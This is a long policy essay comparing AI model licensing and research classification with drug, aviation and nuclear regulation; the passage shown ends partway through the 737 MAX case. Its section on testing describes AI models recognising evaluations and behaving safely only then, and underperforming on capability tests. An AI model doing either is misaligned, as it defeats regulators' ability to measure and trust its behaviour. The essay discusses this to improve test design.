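# Licensing AI models and classifying AI research: what precedents from other technologies show

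## The two tools and the argument from precedent

Licensing AI models and classifying AI research are two proposed ways for a government to act on dangerous AI before it does harm. Under a licensing law, a developer would need the state's permission to train or release a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Under a classification law, some findings about how to build such models would be state secrets, even if a private company had paid for the research. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, concludes that a full US regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration already operates a *de facto* licensing system, in which developers need government clearance in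 practice though no statute requires it.

Supporters of both tools argue largely by example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The Atomic Energy Act makes knowledge of nuclear weapons secret. Each of these is a *regulatory precedent*, a non-binding example of how a government handled another technology. It is easily confused with a court precedent, which is a judicial decision that later courts must follow or may find persuasive. Congress's decision to let the FDA keep a drug off the market does not require any judge to accept the same power over software.

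### Licenses and their neighbors

A license is government permission that someone must get before doing or releasing something, and that the government can refuse or later withdraw. *Approval regulation* is a demanding form of licensing in which the applicant must run tests and submit the results, and permission depends on those results.

Licensing differs from the other proposed rules because it lets a regulator refuse permission. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or hand over information about its model. Registration puts the model or the developer on a government list, and an audit checks either of them against a standard. A developer can comply with all three and still release a model that officials think is dangerous, unless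 another law stops it. But registration amounts to licensing if the state penalizes the use of unregistered models and the registrar can reject applicants.

Liability works from the other end. The developer asks nobody's permission, and pays afterwards if a court holds it responsible for harm.

*The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalog of governance proposals, describes licenses for whole organizations and licenses for specific training runs. Another approach regulates how people use a model rather than the model itself. Its advocates say this spares developers a burdensome licensing regime, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counters that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so, because they burden everyone who deploys the technology.

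### Secrecy by law

Research classification is a legal rule or order that makes research findings secret, including privately funded ones, and makes disclosing them punishable. A company can also keep a training method from the public as a trade secret, but it chooses that secrecy and can end it at any time by publishing. Under classification, the company would commit an offense by publishing its own discovery. Export control is narrower. It requires a license to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to a foreign national, but two American engineers can discuss the same knowledge within the United States without a license.

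Ordinarily, a document is open until an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes an exception for certain nuclear weapons information. CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from a Princeton technology policy center, explains that such information is "born secret," meaning it is classified from the moment of its creation, regardless of who created it.

A law on AI research could have an official decide which findings are secret or define them in the statute, and each option has an awkward requirement. The first needs some duty to report, because the official has to learn of a private finding before it gets out. The second needs a definition clear enough for a researcher to recognize that she has just produced a secret.

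### What each tool could reach

The activities that matter most are training a model, releasing its weights, selling access to it through an interface, and publishing the methods used to train it. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the process into hardware, training and deployment, and argues for requirements at every stage. In his example, based on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI at the time, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith wants the requirements to start early because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured computing cluster during training, and a rule that applied only at deployment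 would come too late to prevent this. He also allows for a simpler design with one license at deployment, which the regulator would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely and securely.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from an advocacy group, puts numbers on a similar scheme:

- A *training license* for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of the computation). The applicant must submit plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting the system down.
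- A *compute license* for cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 such operations per second. The holder must track its hardware and verify who its customers are.
- An *application license* for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. The applicant declares the purpose and the sector, and approval is automatic where the product closely resembles one already licensed.

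The first two thresholds are further apart than they look. A data center running at full capacity, at 10^17 operations per second, would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete one training run of 10^25 operations. The compute license would therefore cover many operators who will never train a licensed model on their own. This is useful if the concern is a developer who spreads a run across several sites, but most of the paperwork would fall on operators who pose no such risk.

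Licensing should treat publishing a model's weights differently from selling access to the model. A company that sells access keeps the weights on its own servers, so the state can attach continuing conditions to the license (Smith suggests monitoring what goes into the model and what comes out). If the state withdraws the license, the company can switch the service off. Once a developer has published the weights, withdrawing its license doesn't affect the copies, so the state's only effective decision is whether to allow publication.

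Licensing is a poor fit for training methods because researchers would need permission to publish a paper, which is censorship in the old sense of the word. If a government wants to restrict publication at all, classification is a more direct way to do it. Classification could also cover model weights, but it is of little use for regulating paid access, where customers receive answers and never see the method.

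### The argument

Calls for licensing came quickly in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged regulation at a Senate hearing that May, and Guha and colleagues cite his testimony among the proposals to require a license. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, suggested to Congress an FDA-like regime for AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included a license for advanced models. The safety standards then under discussion included risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny of model behavior, and monitoring after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested the same year that studying other regulated fields could improve the design of rules for advanced AI.

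Opposition came just as quickly. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warned that licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power in unsustainable ways. Smith, who argued for licensing six months later, partly agreed, accepting that an overbroad regime could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. He still favored licensing because some advanced AI could cause harms so severe that a regime for developing it safely might be more appropriate than one that applies only after the damage.

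*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) is the fullest legal treatment of the two tools together. Alex Mark wrote it as a research fellow, mentored by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It supports the following argument, set out here as premises.

1. The harm from frontier AI may be irreversible, so rules must act before it happens.
2. Governments already license other dangerous technologies, or keep knowledge of them secret.
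3. Those controls were lawful, and they worked.
4. AI is similar to those technologies in the respects that matter.

Therefore governments can, and should, license frontier models and classify some AI research.

Mark does not specifically endorse prioritizing these policies over others, but he calls them sound. Under his proposal, Congress would give a new or existing agency explicit authority over both tools and exempt it from the slowest steps of ordinary rulemaking. The licensing agency would apply clear standards and decide promptly. A developer could challenge a refusal in court, where the government would have to justify it. He favors licenses that lapse unless the developer renews them, and standards that apply as early as the planning of a model. Secrecy rules would not impose blanket bans on research and would cover only direct, immediate and irreparable threats to public safety.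 Most of these conditions address the requirements of free speech and due process law. MIRI's note on the publication page describes the project as outside its team's expertise and as "a starting point for future work."

Mark himself weakens the claim of similarity more than the other claims. He models the classification of AI research on the Atomic Energy Act, but points out that a bomb requires materials the public mostly cannot get, while people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on personal computers. He also expects more efficient algorithms to make specialized hardware matter less over time.

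If hardware stops being the obstacle, licensing large training runs restricts less, and knowledge becomes the main thing left to control. But secrecy is also hardest to enforce in that case, because there is no material like uranium to guard once a secret gets out.

### Speculative harm, and the case for waiting

The most direct criticism has been of the premise about irreversible harm. Guha and colleagues open with a scare from 2010, when Craig Venter announced what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing. Commentators worried that amateurs would build pathogens at home, and one article imagined a virus aimed at the president's DNA. Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, warned against overregulation. The feared disasters did not happen, and a later Wilson Center study found that most do-it-yourself biologists were still learning the basics.

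Guha and colleagues see the same pattern in the AI debate of 2023. In a much-reported exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour, and the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They add that a smaller, specialized model, which was not a language model, had generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. They suggest that controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may do more to prevent bioweapons than controlling chatbots.

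Their comparison tested ChatGPT as it was by 2024, so it doesn't settle anything about models released since. The synthetic biology story is even weaker evidence because it is itself an argument from a single precedent, and someone with the opposite view could cite a danger that officials dismissed and that later occurred. Despite these weaknesses, it is still reasonable to expect anyone making a proposal to state which harm it would prevent, and by how much compared with other controls.

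Others hold that existing law is enough. *Freedom First*, from the Advocates, a group opposed to licensing, says that employment law already covers hiring tools that discriminate, fraud law covers systems that cheat consumers, and defamation law covers deepfakes. All of these examples involve an identifiable victim who can still sue and a loss that money can roughly compensate, so they don't address irreversible harm.

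Even for ordinary harm, liability has gaps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether current frameworks suit general-purpose AI. Victims struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the people who use it. Lawmakers can close some of these gaps. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that the debate has been dominated by rules that apply before harm occurs and has paid too little attention to compensation. It cites the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, and an AI Liability Directive that the EU never adopted, as attempts to ease the victim's burden of proof. One method is a rebuttable presumption, which means a court treats the system as defective unless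 the developer shows otherwise.

Insurance could give liability some of the preventive force of a license. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that the reach of this private regulation depends on how far liability extends, and notes that insurers have sometimes helped clients use legal tactics to avoid paying. For catastrophes that nobody can insure, *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. No court could collect these damages after such a catastrophe, so courts would have to impose them for smaller accidents that reach trial.

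The reply to the liability argument is therefore good but narrow. The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so for larger disasters some rule has to apply before the harm occurs. That rule need not be a license. It could be a duty to secure the weights, or an audit with consequences. Liability also has an advantage over licensing, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which model will do harm. A licensing agency has to make that prediction from tests, and Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy." *Radical Optionality* names two further drawbacks of precaution: the movement of AI development to countries with less oversight and the delay of benefits.

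### Three things a precedent can show

The phrase "Lawful, and they worked" combines several claims. A regulatory precedent can help show whether a control is lawful, whether an agency can run it, and whether it reduces harm. Guha and colleagues raise the last two questions when they ask whether compliance with an AI rule is feasible and whether it would materially reduce the targeted harm at a feasible cost.

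The answers can differ, even for a single precedent. In early 2023, secret US assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service, even though the agencies had decades of practice at keeping documents secret. The government identified the leaker, Jack Teixeira, and he pleaded guilty, so the law was enforced, but it had not prevented the leak. Conversely, an agency might run a licensing system very well for a product that nobody would call speech, but that success would not show whether a court would allow the same system for software.

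Writers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same precedent by emphasizing different parts of it. Mark reads the Atomic Energy Act as a template for keeping research secret. An essay in The National Interest (2025) treats the 1954 revision of the Act as an example of clear, centralized rules that encourage commercial development. Neither reading is false, because the revision kept the secrecy and also opened nuclear information to industry.

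### Choosing precedents systematically

One defense against this is to set the criteria before looking at the cases. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) did so for US federal agencies in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, which they describe as the first exercise of its kind. They observe that earlier case studies for advanced AI mostly relied on researchers' intuitions about which cases were relevant.

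They began with six features that seemed to matter for an AI regulator and chose a numerical measure for each. They measured the strictness of an agency's rules by counting the words in the Code of Federal Regulations that imply a restriction, and its expertise by the share of staff with a doctorate. For enforcement, they took each agency's 1,000 largest fines since 2000 and kept those against companies now in the S&P 500. They measured risk assessment and the assessment of uncertainty by counting relevant terms in the regulations. They dropped the sixth measure, attention to improbable but catastrophic risks, because it gave no valid results. They used five expert interviews as a check.

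They list sixteen agencies at or above the 95th percentile overall. The table gives percentile ranks for the two highest and for the three that people cite most often in arguments about AI.

| Agency | Strictness | Expertise | Enforcement | Risk assessment | Uncertainty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Federal Reserve | 93 | 99 | 86 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
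| NRC | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| FDA | 98 | no data | 90 | 95 | 0 | 97 |
| FAA | 98 | no data | 78 | 94 | 98 | 96 |

The ranks don't show how far the top agency is ahead of the others. On a scale that keeps the distances between agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency scores 1, the Federal Reserve 0.54 and the average agency 0.03. So the familiar precedents pass the test, but an environmental regulator and several financial regulators rank above them in the search, and people who write about AI have given those regulators much less attention.

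Anderson-Samways and colleagues say that their list offers suggestions for further study, not endorsements, and their method supports no more than that. Counting restrictive words shows that an agency writes strict rules, which is some evidence that it can run a demanding system. The count is not evidence that the rules reduced harm. Showing that would also require a comparison with agencies that have weak rules, and the search was designed to find high scorers. The measure they had to drop is also the one closest to the premise about irreversible harm. They mention secrecy regimes only when they suggest looking at the Defense Department's rules on classified information. The nearest counterpart for research controls is *Restricting dangerous research*, which reviews past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological work field by field, without a scoring method.

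The FDA's row shows how rough the counts are. The agency routinely judges uncertain evidence about drugs, yet it scores zero for uncertainty because of the wording of its regulations, and its highest-scoring regulation concerns food labels. The FDA is attractive as a model for AI because it can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer's own trials have shown that the drug is safe and works, but none of the five measures covers this power.

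## Medicines: approval after tests

The FDA's power to keep a drug off the market comes late in a long sequence of smaller permissions. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe that sequence before asking whether it could work for frontier models. A new drug goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company tests the molecule in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for trials on people. The FDA can order changes to the trials, or stop them, at any point.
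3. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phase II and Phase III trials examine safety and efficacy (whether the drug works) in people who have it.
4. The company submits a new drug application, a massive file of trial and manufacturing data. FDA staff weigh the benefits against the risks, and the agency approves or refuses.
5. The FDA also reviews the label. The company may advertise only the effects it has established before the agency, and must disclose side effects.
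6. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA inspects factories, collects reports of harm, searches health records and often orders further trials.
7. If new risks emerge, the FDA can seek a stronger warning on the label or take the drug off the market.

Companies cooperate mainly because they will need the agency to approve their future drugs. A drug company earns most from its newest products, partly because the patents on older ones expire, so even a profitable firm has a reason to keep the agency's trust. The same should hold for AI developers, who replace their best models every few months.

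The FDA has significantly less power over drugs after approving them, and a significantly weaker record of using that power, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with experts on the agency. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

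### What Congress added in 1938 and 1962

For decades the federal government could not block most new medicines before they went on sale. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let it police labels and remove products, but only once they were on the market. After a sulfanilamide elixir poisoned more than a hundred people, many of them children, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse an application.

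The 1962 amendments grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959, where witnesses accused drug companies of patenting minor variants of old drugs and selling them at high prices with exaggerated claims. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted on these complaints without thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the government regulated only lightly.

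The amendments tightened control of such experiments. They also required proof of efficacy, which answered Kefauver's complaint about worthless drugs, and removed the 180-day limit, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. The simpler safety veto of 1938 was enough to block thalidomide, so the case is better evidence for that veto than for the whole modern system, which people often cite it to support.

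### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman, an economist, tried to work out whether patients had gained from the amendments, starting with the number of new drugs. In his figures, a "new chemical entity" is a drug with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Most of the other new drugs are combinations of old ones.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
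| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

A fall after 1962 doesn't prove that the law caused it, so Peltzman estimated how many new entities companies would have introduced anyway. He fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

*n* = −2990 + 471*X* + 46*P* − 0.67*N*

Here *n* is the number of new chemical entities in a year. *X* is the logarithm of prescriptions sold and *P* is the logarithm of spending on physicians, both as three-year averages centered two years earlier. *N* is the number of new entities that companies had introduced since 1945. The idea is that a growing market makes companies want more drugs to sell, while the stock of existing drugs reduces the need for new ones. The equation accounts for 80 percent of the variation in *n* before the law. For the years after the law, it predicts an average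 of about 41 new entities a year, but the actual average was 16.

Having fewer new drugs could still have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman compared demand for new drugs one year and four years after launch. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of drugs launched before then should have dropped sharply as doctors learned from experience, but they hardly dropped. For one year's new drugs, he estimated that $0.4 million was wasted on ineffective ones in the first year after launch. The consumer surplus from all that year's new drugs, meaning their value to buyers beyond the price paid, was $43 million. Allowing for the years over which drugs stay useful, he concluded that the amendments cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

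The baseline is open to doubt. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but his equation rests on only fifteen yearly observations. If introductions had stayed at 27, the law would account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. They might have stayed low even without the law, because companies had run short of easy discoveries or become more cautious after thalidomide. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly addresses this. A worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries, but US introductions of new entities fell from 1.13 times Britain's in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71.

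Sales are also a weak measure of whether a drug works, because patients often recover on their own and can credit a useless drug for years. Peltzman checked his result against evaluations by the American Medical Association. By a deliberately broad standard, he counted 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs fell by about half, although the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. He gives this little weight because the total value of new drugs fell as well, but it suggests that the FDA was screening out doubtful drugs at a higher rate than others.

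Peltzman's largest omission is safety, which he leaves to a longer study. His figures would not include a disaster that the stricter trial rules prevented. He also measures what the 1962 requirements added to an existing veto. His estimate is therefore a reason for caution about requiring proof that a product works and about unlimited review times. It is weak evidence about the cost of a license that depends on safety alone, which is the kind most proposals for frontier AI involve.

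### Faster reviews and user fees

In the 1950s an FDA review took seven months on average. The process later slowed, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews. The AI Now Institute accepts that the fees give the FDA adequate resources, but objects that the agency must regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage over their regulator.

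Fees can speed up only the agency's part of the work. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments done before the decision. Peltzman's figures are consistent with this. He estimated that research spending in 1963–69 was $13.4 million per new drug or its equivalent, and that it would have been $6.9 million if the law had not changed.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, examines two cases in which the FDA lowered the barriers to approval. After Congress renewed the fee program for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. In the study's model, easier entry for generics discourages innovation, but the gain from competition outweighs that loss. The study also credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. Both cases suggest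 that delay is partly a choice, but neither is a close guide to frontier models, because a generic copies a drug the FDA already knows well and the pandemic made the harm from waiting unusually obvious.

### When is it still the approved product?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product and the company, can see that tests are taking place, and knows roughly which harms to look for. They think frontier AI currently meets these conditions poorly, but they do not call approval regulation impossible.

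The first difficulty is defining the product. Suppose a developer obtains a license to release a chat model. The developer tested it with a particular system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. One line told the model to refuse help with dangerous biology. The model had no access to other software during testing.

A month later the developer shortens the prompt and drops that line. If the weights define the product, as the molecule defines a drug, the license still applies because the weights haven't changed. But the test results may no longer apply, and only running the tests again would show how many of the refusals depended on the missing line.

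The developer then connects the model to a web browser, an email account and a program that runs code, again without changing the weights. A mistake that used to produce a bad paragraph can now result in an unintended message or a deleted file. This may well be the most dangerous of the changes, and a license tied to the weights would not account for it.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here a few thousand customer service conversations. This changes the weights, so under the drug rule the model is a new product that needs a new application, even if the only effect is a politer tone. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, and it is hard to tell whether it has done so by comparing the old and new weights.

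A drug has a fixed formula, so a laboratory can check whether a tablet contains the approved molecule. The FDA can also combine reports from thousands of patients, because they all concern the same substance. Six months after the chat model's release, an incident report might refer to any of a dozen versions, and the regulator would have to decide which of the others it applies to.

One solution is to license an exact combination of weights, prompt and tools, but then the developer needs permission for every edit. Licensing a range seems more practical. The license could list the permitted tools, require certain lines in the prompt, and require new tests after any fine-tuning beyond a set amount. ControlAI's proposed automatic approval for products that closely resemble licensed ones takes a similar approach, but someone still has to define "closely." Licensing a range also depends on the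 developer controlling the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them, the prompt or the tools without telling the regulator.

Medicine has a milder version of the problem. Doctors can prescribe a drug for purposes not on its label, but they have training and professional duties, and insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment they consider useless. The AI Now Institute calls these groups a second line of defense and finds few equivalents in AI. Carpenter and Ezell add that firms deploying a model often lack the expertise, or the access to the developer's information, to test it properly.

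### Unknown harms and tests that a model can recognize

Perhaps the most serious doubt Carpenter and Ezell raise is whether AI can be tested the way drugs are. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver. They can measure the damage, estimate its probability from a large sample and predict its effect on a patient. AI regulators may be able to list a possible harm but not estimate its probability, a situation that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. Worse, the list may be incomplete, and a test can only cover a harm that somebody has thought of.

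Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests, which estimate how an institution would cope with bad economic conditions, but none of the scenarios included a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is also limited to the scenarios that testers choose. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against overcorrecting, because a regulator that refused approval whenever it could imagine a catastrophe could never approve anything.

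Even for a known harm, the regulator needs an endpoint. In a drug trial, this is the outcome that decides whether the drug has succeeded, and the FDA and the manufacturer agree on it for the disease being treated. Some trials use a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumor, because it appears sooner than the outcome people care about, such as longer survival. A surrogate is useful only while it predicts that outcome.

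Any endpoint measured before a model's release is a surrogate in this sense. The regulator might count how often the model gives usable help with a dangerous request in 10,000 test conversations, but the outcome that matters is how often it will do so for real users. A tumor responds to a drug in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model may behave differently in a test because the conversation can contain clues that it is a test.

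A simple calculation shows the damage this can do. Let *d* be the rate of harmful answers in real use and *r* the share of tests that the model recognizes. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, the measured rate is

(1 − *r*) × *d*

If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 2 percent, 10,000 tests should produce about 200 of them. But if the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and answers those safely, the tests produce about 20, and the measured rate is 0.2 percent. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

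Carpenter and Ezell raised this concern in 2024, citing research on how training might encourage good behavior specifically during tests. It has since become more pressing because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. A trial would still need to estimate *r* for the particular model and how much the model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test.

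Drug trials have problems when people know what they are being given, so researchers conceal who receives the drug and who receives a placebo. The nearest equivalent for AI would be tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, perhaps built from real conversations. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining tests of behavior with interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and with trials in more realistic settings. An endpoint could also measure what a model can do when testers push it as hard as they can, rather than how it usually behaves. This is somewhat safer, but a model that recognizes the test could still underperform.

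### Harm to people who never used the product

A drug mostly affects the person who takes it. The FDA can therefore compare benefits and harms within one group of patients, and a cancer patient may reasonably accept side effects that nobody would accept from a headache pill. With a frontier model, a customer may benefit while strangers are harmed, so a regulator that looked only at satisfied users would miss the harm. For example, the model might help someone build a weapon. The AI Now Institute notes a more everyday case, in which an employer chooses a hiring system but job applicants bear its mistakes.

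Carpenter and Ezell expect foundation models to carry "highly diffusive and contagious" risks, so a country that licensed its own developers strictly would still be exposed to models from elsewhere. They consider common international rules far more important for AI than for medicines. Strict rules might drive developers abroad, but the history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism. European regulators long had weaker standards than the FDA, but they moved toward the American approach rather than the reverse.

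This kind of risk also limits how far the phases of drug trials can be applied to AI. A company can give a new drug to a small group of patients and stop if they become ill. A developer can also release a model to a small group of users, but one of them could use it to harm people outside the group. A failed drug can be stored with little risk, while an unapproved model may be stolen because it is valuable. Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, therefore consider requiring approval before a large training run, when there is no finished product to test.

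### What the FDA can still teach

In Carpenter and Ezell's account, regulators learned how to approve drugs over most of a century, with help from advances in pharmacology and statistics. They suggest that AI regulators could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and the reporting of test results and incidents, and use what they learn to design better tests. Two features of frontier AI might help regulators. Large training runs need so much computing power that data center operators may be able to detect them, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Cheaper training methods would weaken both advantages.

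The AI Now Institute, by contrast, thinks FDA-style approval fits finished applications best, because an application has a purpose it can be tested against. For base models, the institute looks instead to financial regulation, which addresses risk to a whole system, and to a duty to document the model and its training data. Advocates of frontier licensing want to apply the FDA precedent to base models, where the institute thinks it fits worst.

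The institute also wants developers to show that their systems work. It argues that a regulator cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. That argument is persuasive when a developer claims its tool can detect cancer, but the maker of a general-purpose model usually promises nothing so specific. Peltzman's estimate, though flawed, is also a reason to expect an efficacy requirement to be expensive. A frontier regulator that looked only at safety would avoid much of that expense, but it would have to decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing how much the public benefits.

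The information that drug approval yields may be easier to reproduce for AI than the approval itself. Before the FDA could demand evidence, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked. Since 2007 the agency has had to publish its analysis behind new drug approvals, which sometimes contradicts the manufacturer's. An AI agency could demand and publish similar records even without a reliable endpoint on which to base a refusal.

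Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually has a drawback. The FDA got its veto over new drugs after an elixir had killed more than a hundred people, and the country could recover from that and write a better law. They concede that the most severe AI risks might leave conditions that are hard to escape. That is an argument for adopting strict rules before the tests are good enough to support them.

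## Aircraft and nuclear reactors: certified designs and staged permits

Aviation and nuclear regulators compare each design with engineering standards written in advance, because they cannot deliberately cause plane crashes or reactor meltdowns to learn how dangerous a design is. The FDA can learn how dangerous a drug is from trials in volunteers. Because the FAA and the NRC begin their review while the product is still a set of drawings, they are closer models than the FDA for an AI license that starts before training.

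### Three certificates for one airliner

A new airliner needs three kinds of FAA approval. A *type certificate* approves the design of the aircraft and all its parts, and a *production certificate* allows the manufacturer to build copies (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). An *airworthiness certificate* confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), airlines generally cannot operate an aircraft without a standard airworthiness certificate, and a manufacturer generally needs a type certificate before it can get production approval.

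Separate approvals make it easier to locate a fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have secured it were missing. The approved design included those bolts, so the fault lay in production, and the FAA could ground similar aircraft for inspection without reopening its approval of the design. For frontier AI, a production certificate would be less useful than a type certificate or some approval of the data centers that hold the weights, because copies of a model's weights are identical.

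When a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, it and the FAA first settle the *certification basis*, a list of the rules that the aircraft must satisfy. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes a licensing scheme for frontier AI modeled on the FAA's, quotes some of these rules to show how specific they are. Once a twin-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Emergency lights must work for ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. The manufacturer then chooses a test or analysis for each rule and carries it out, and the FAA decides whether the results show compliance.

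Many of the rules depend on failure rates. Dourado, in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, gives the target for airliners as no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight-hours. Nobody could demonstrate this by flying. If an aircraft flies *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so the demonstration would take three billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. For two independent sensors, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

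10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is comfortably within the target, but a single sensor would miss it by a factor of 10,000.

The target applies in full only to catastrophic failures. FAA guidance allows a "hazardous" failure about once in ten million hours and a "major" one about once in 100,000. A single sensor can therefore be acceptable or forbidden depending on how bad the engineers think its failure would be.

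### The 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every finding itself. Its Organization Designation Authorization program lets a manufacturer's own employees make some findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing's employees, including the plan that covered MCAS. In March 2017 the FAA certified the MAX as the twelfth derivative of a design it had first approved in 1967.

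Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. On both flights, a faulty reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control. In its account of the redesign, the FAA (2022) lists the safety issues as MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its ability to repeat its command, and how far it could move the tail.

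Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. By the arithmetic above, one sensor was reliable enough for that classification. The calculation was sound, but the assumption about pilots was wrong. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so pilots were expected to respond quickly to software they didn't know existed.

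The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Boeing had increased MCAS's power over the tail about fourfold during flight tests in 2016. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

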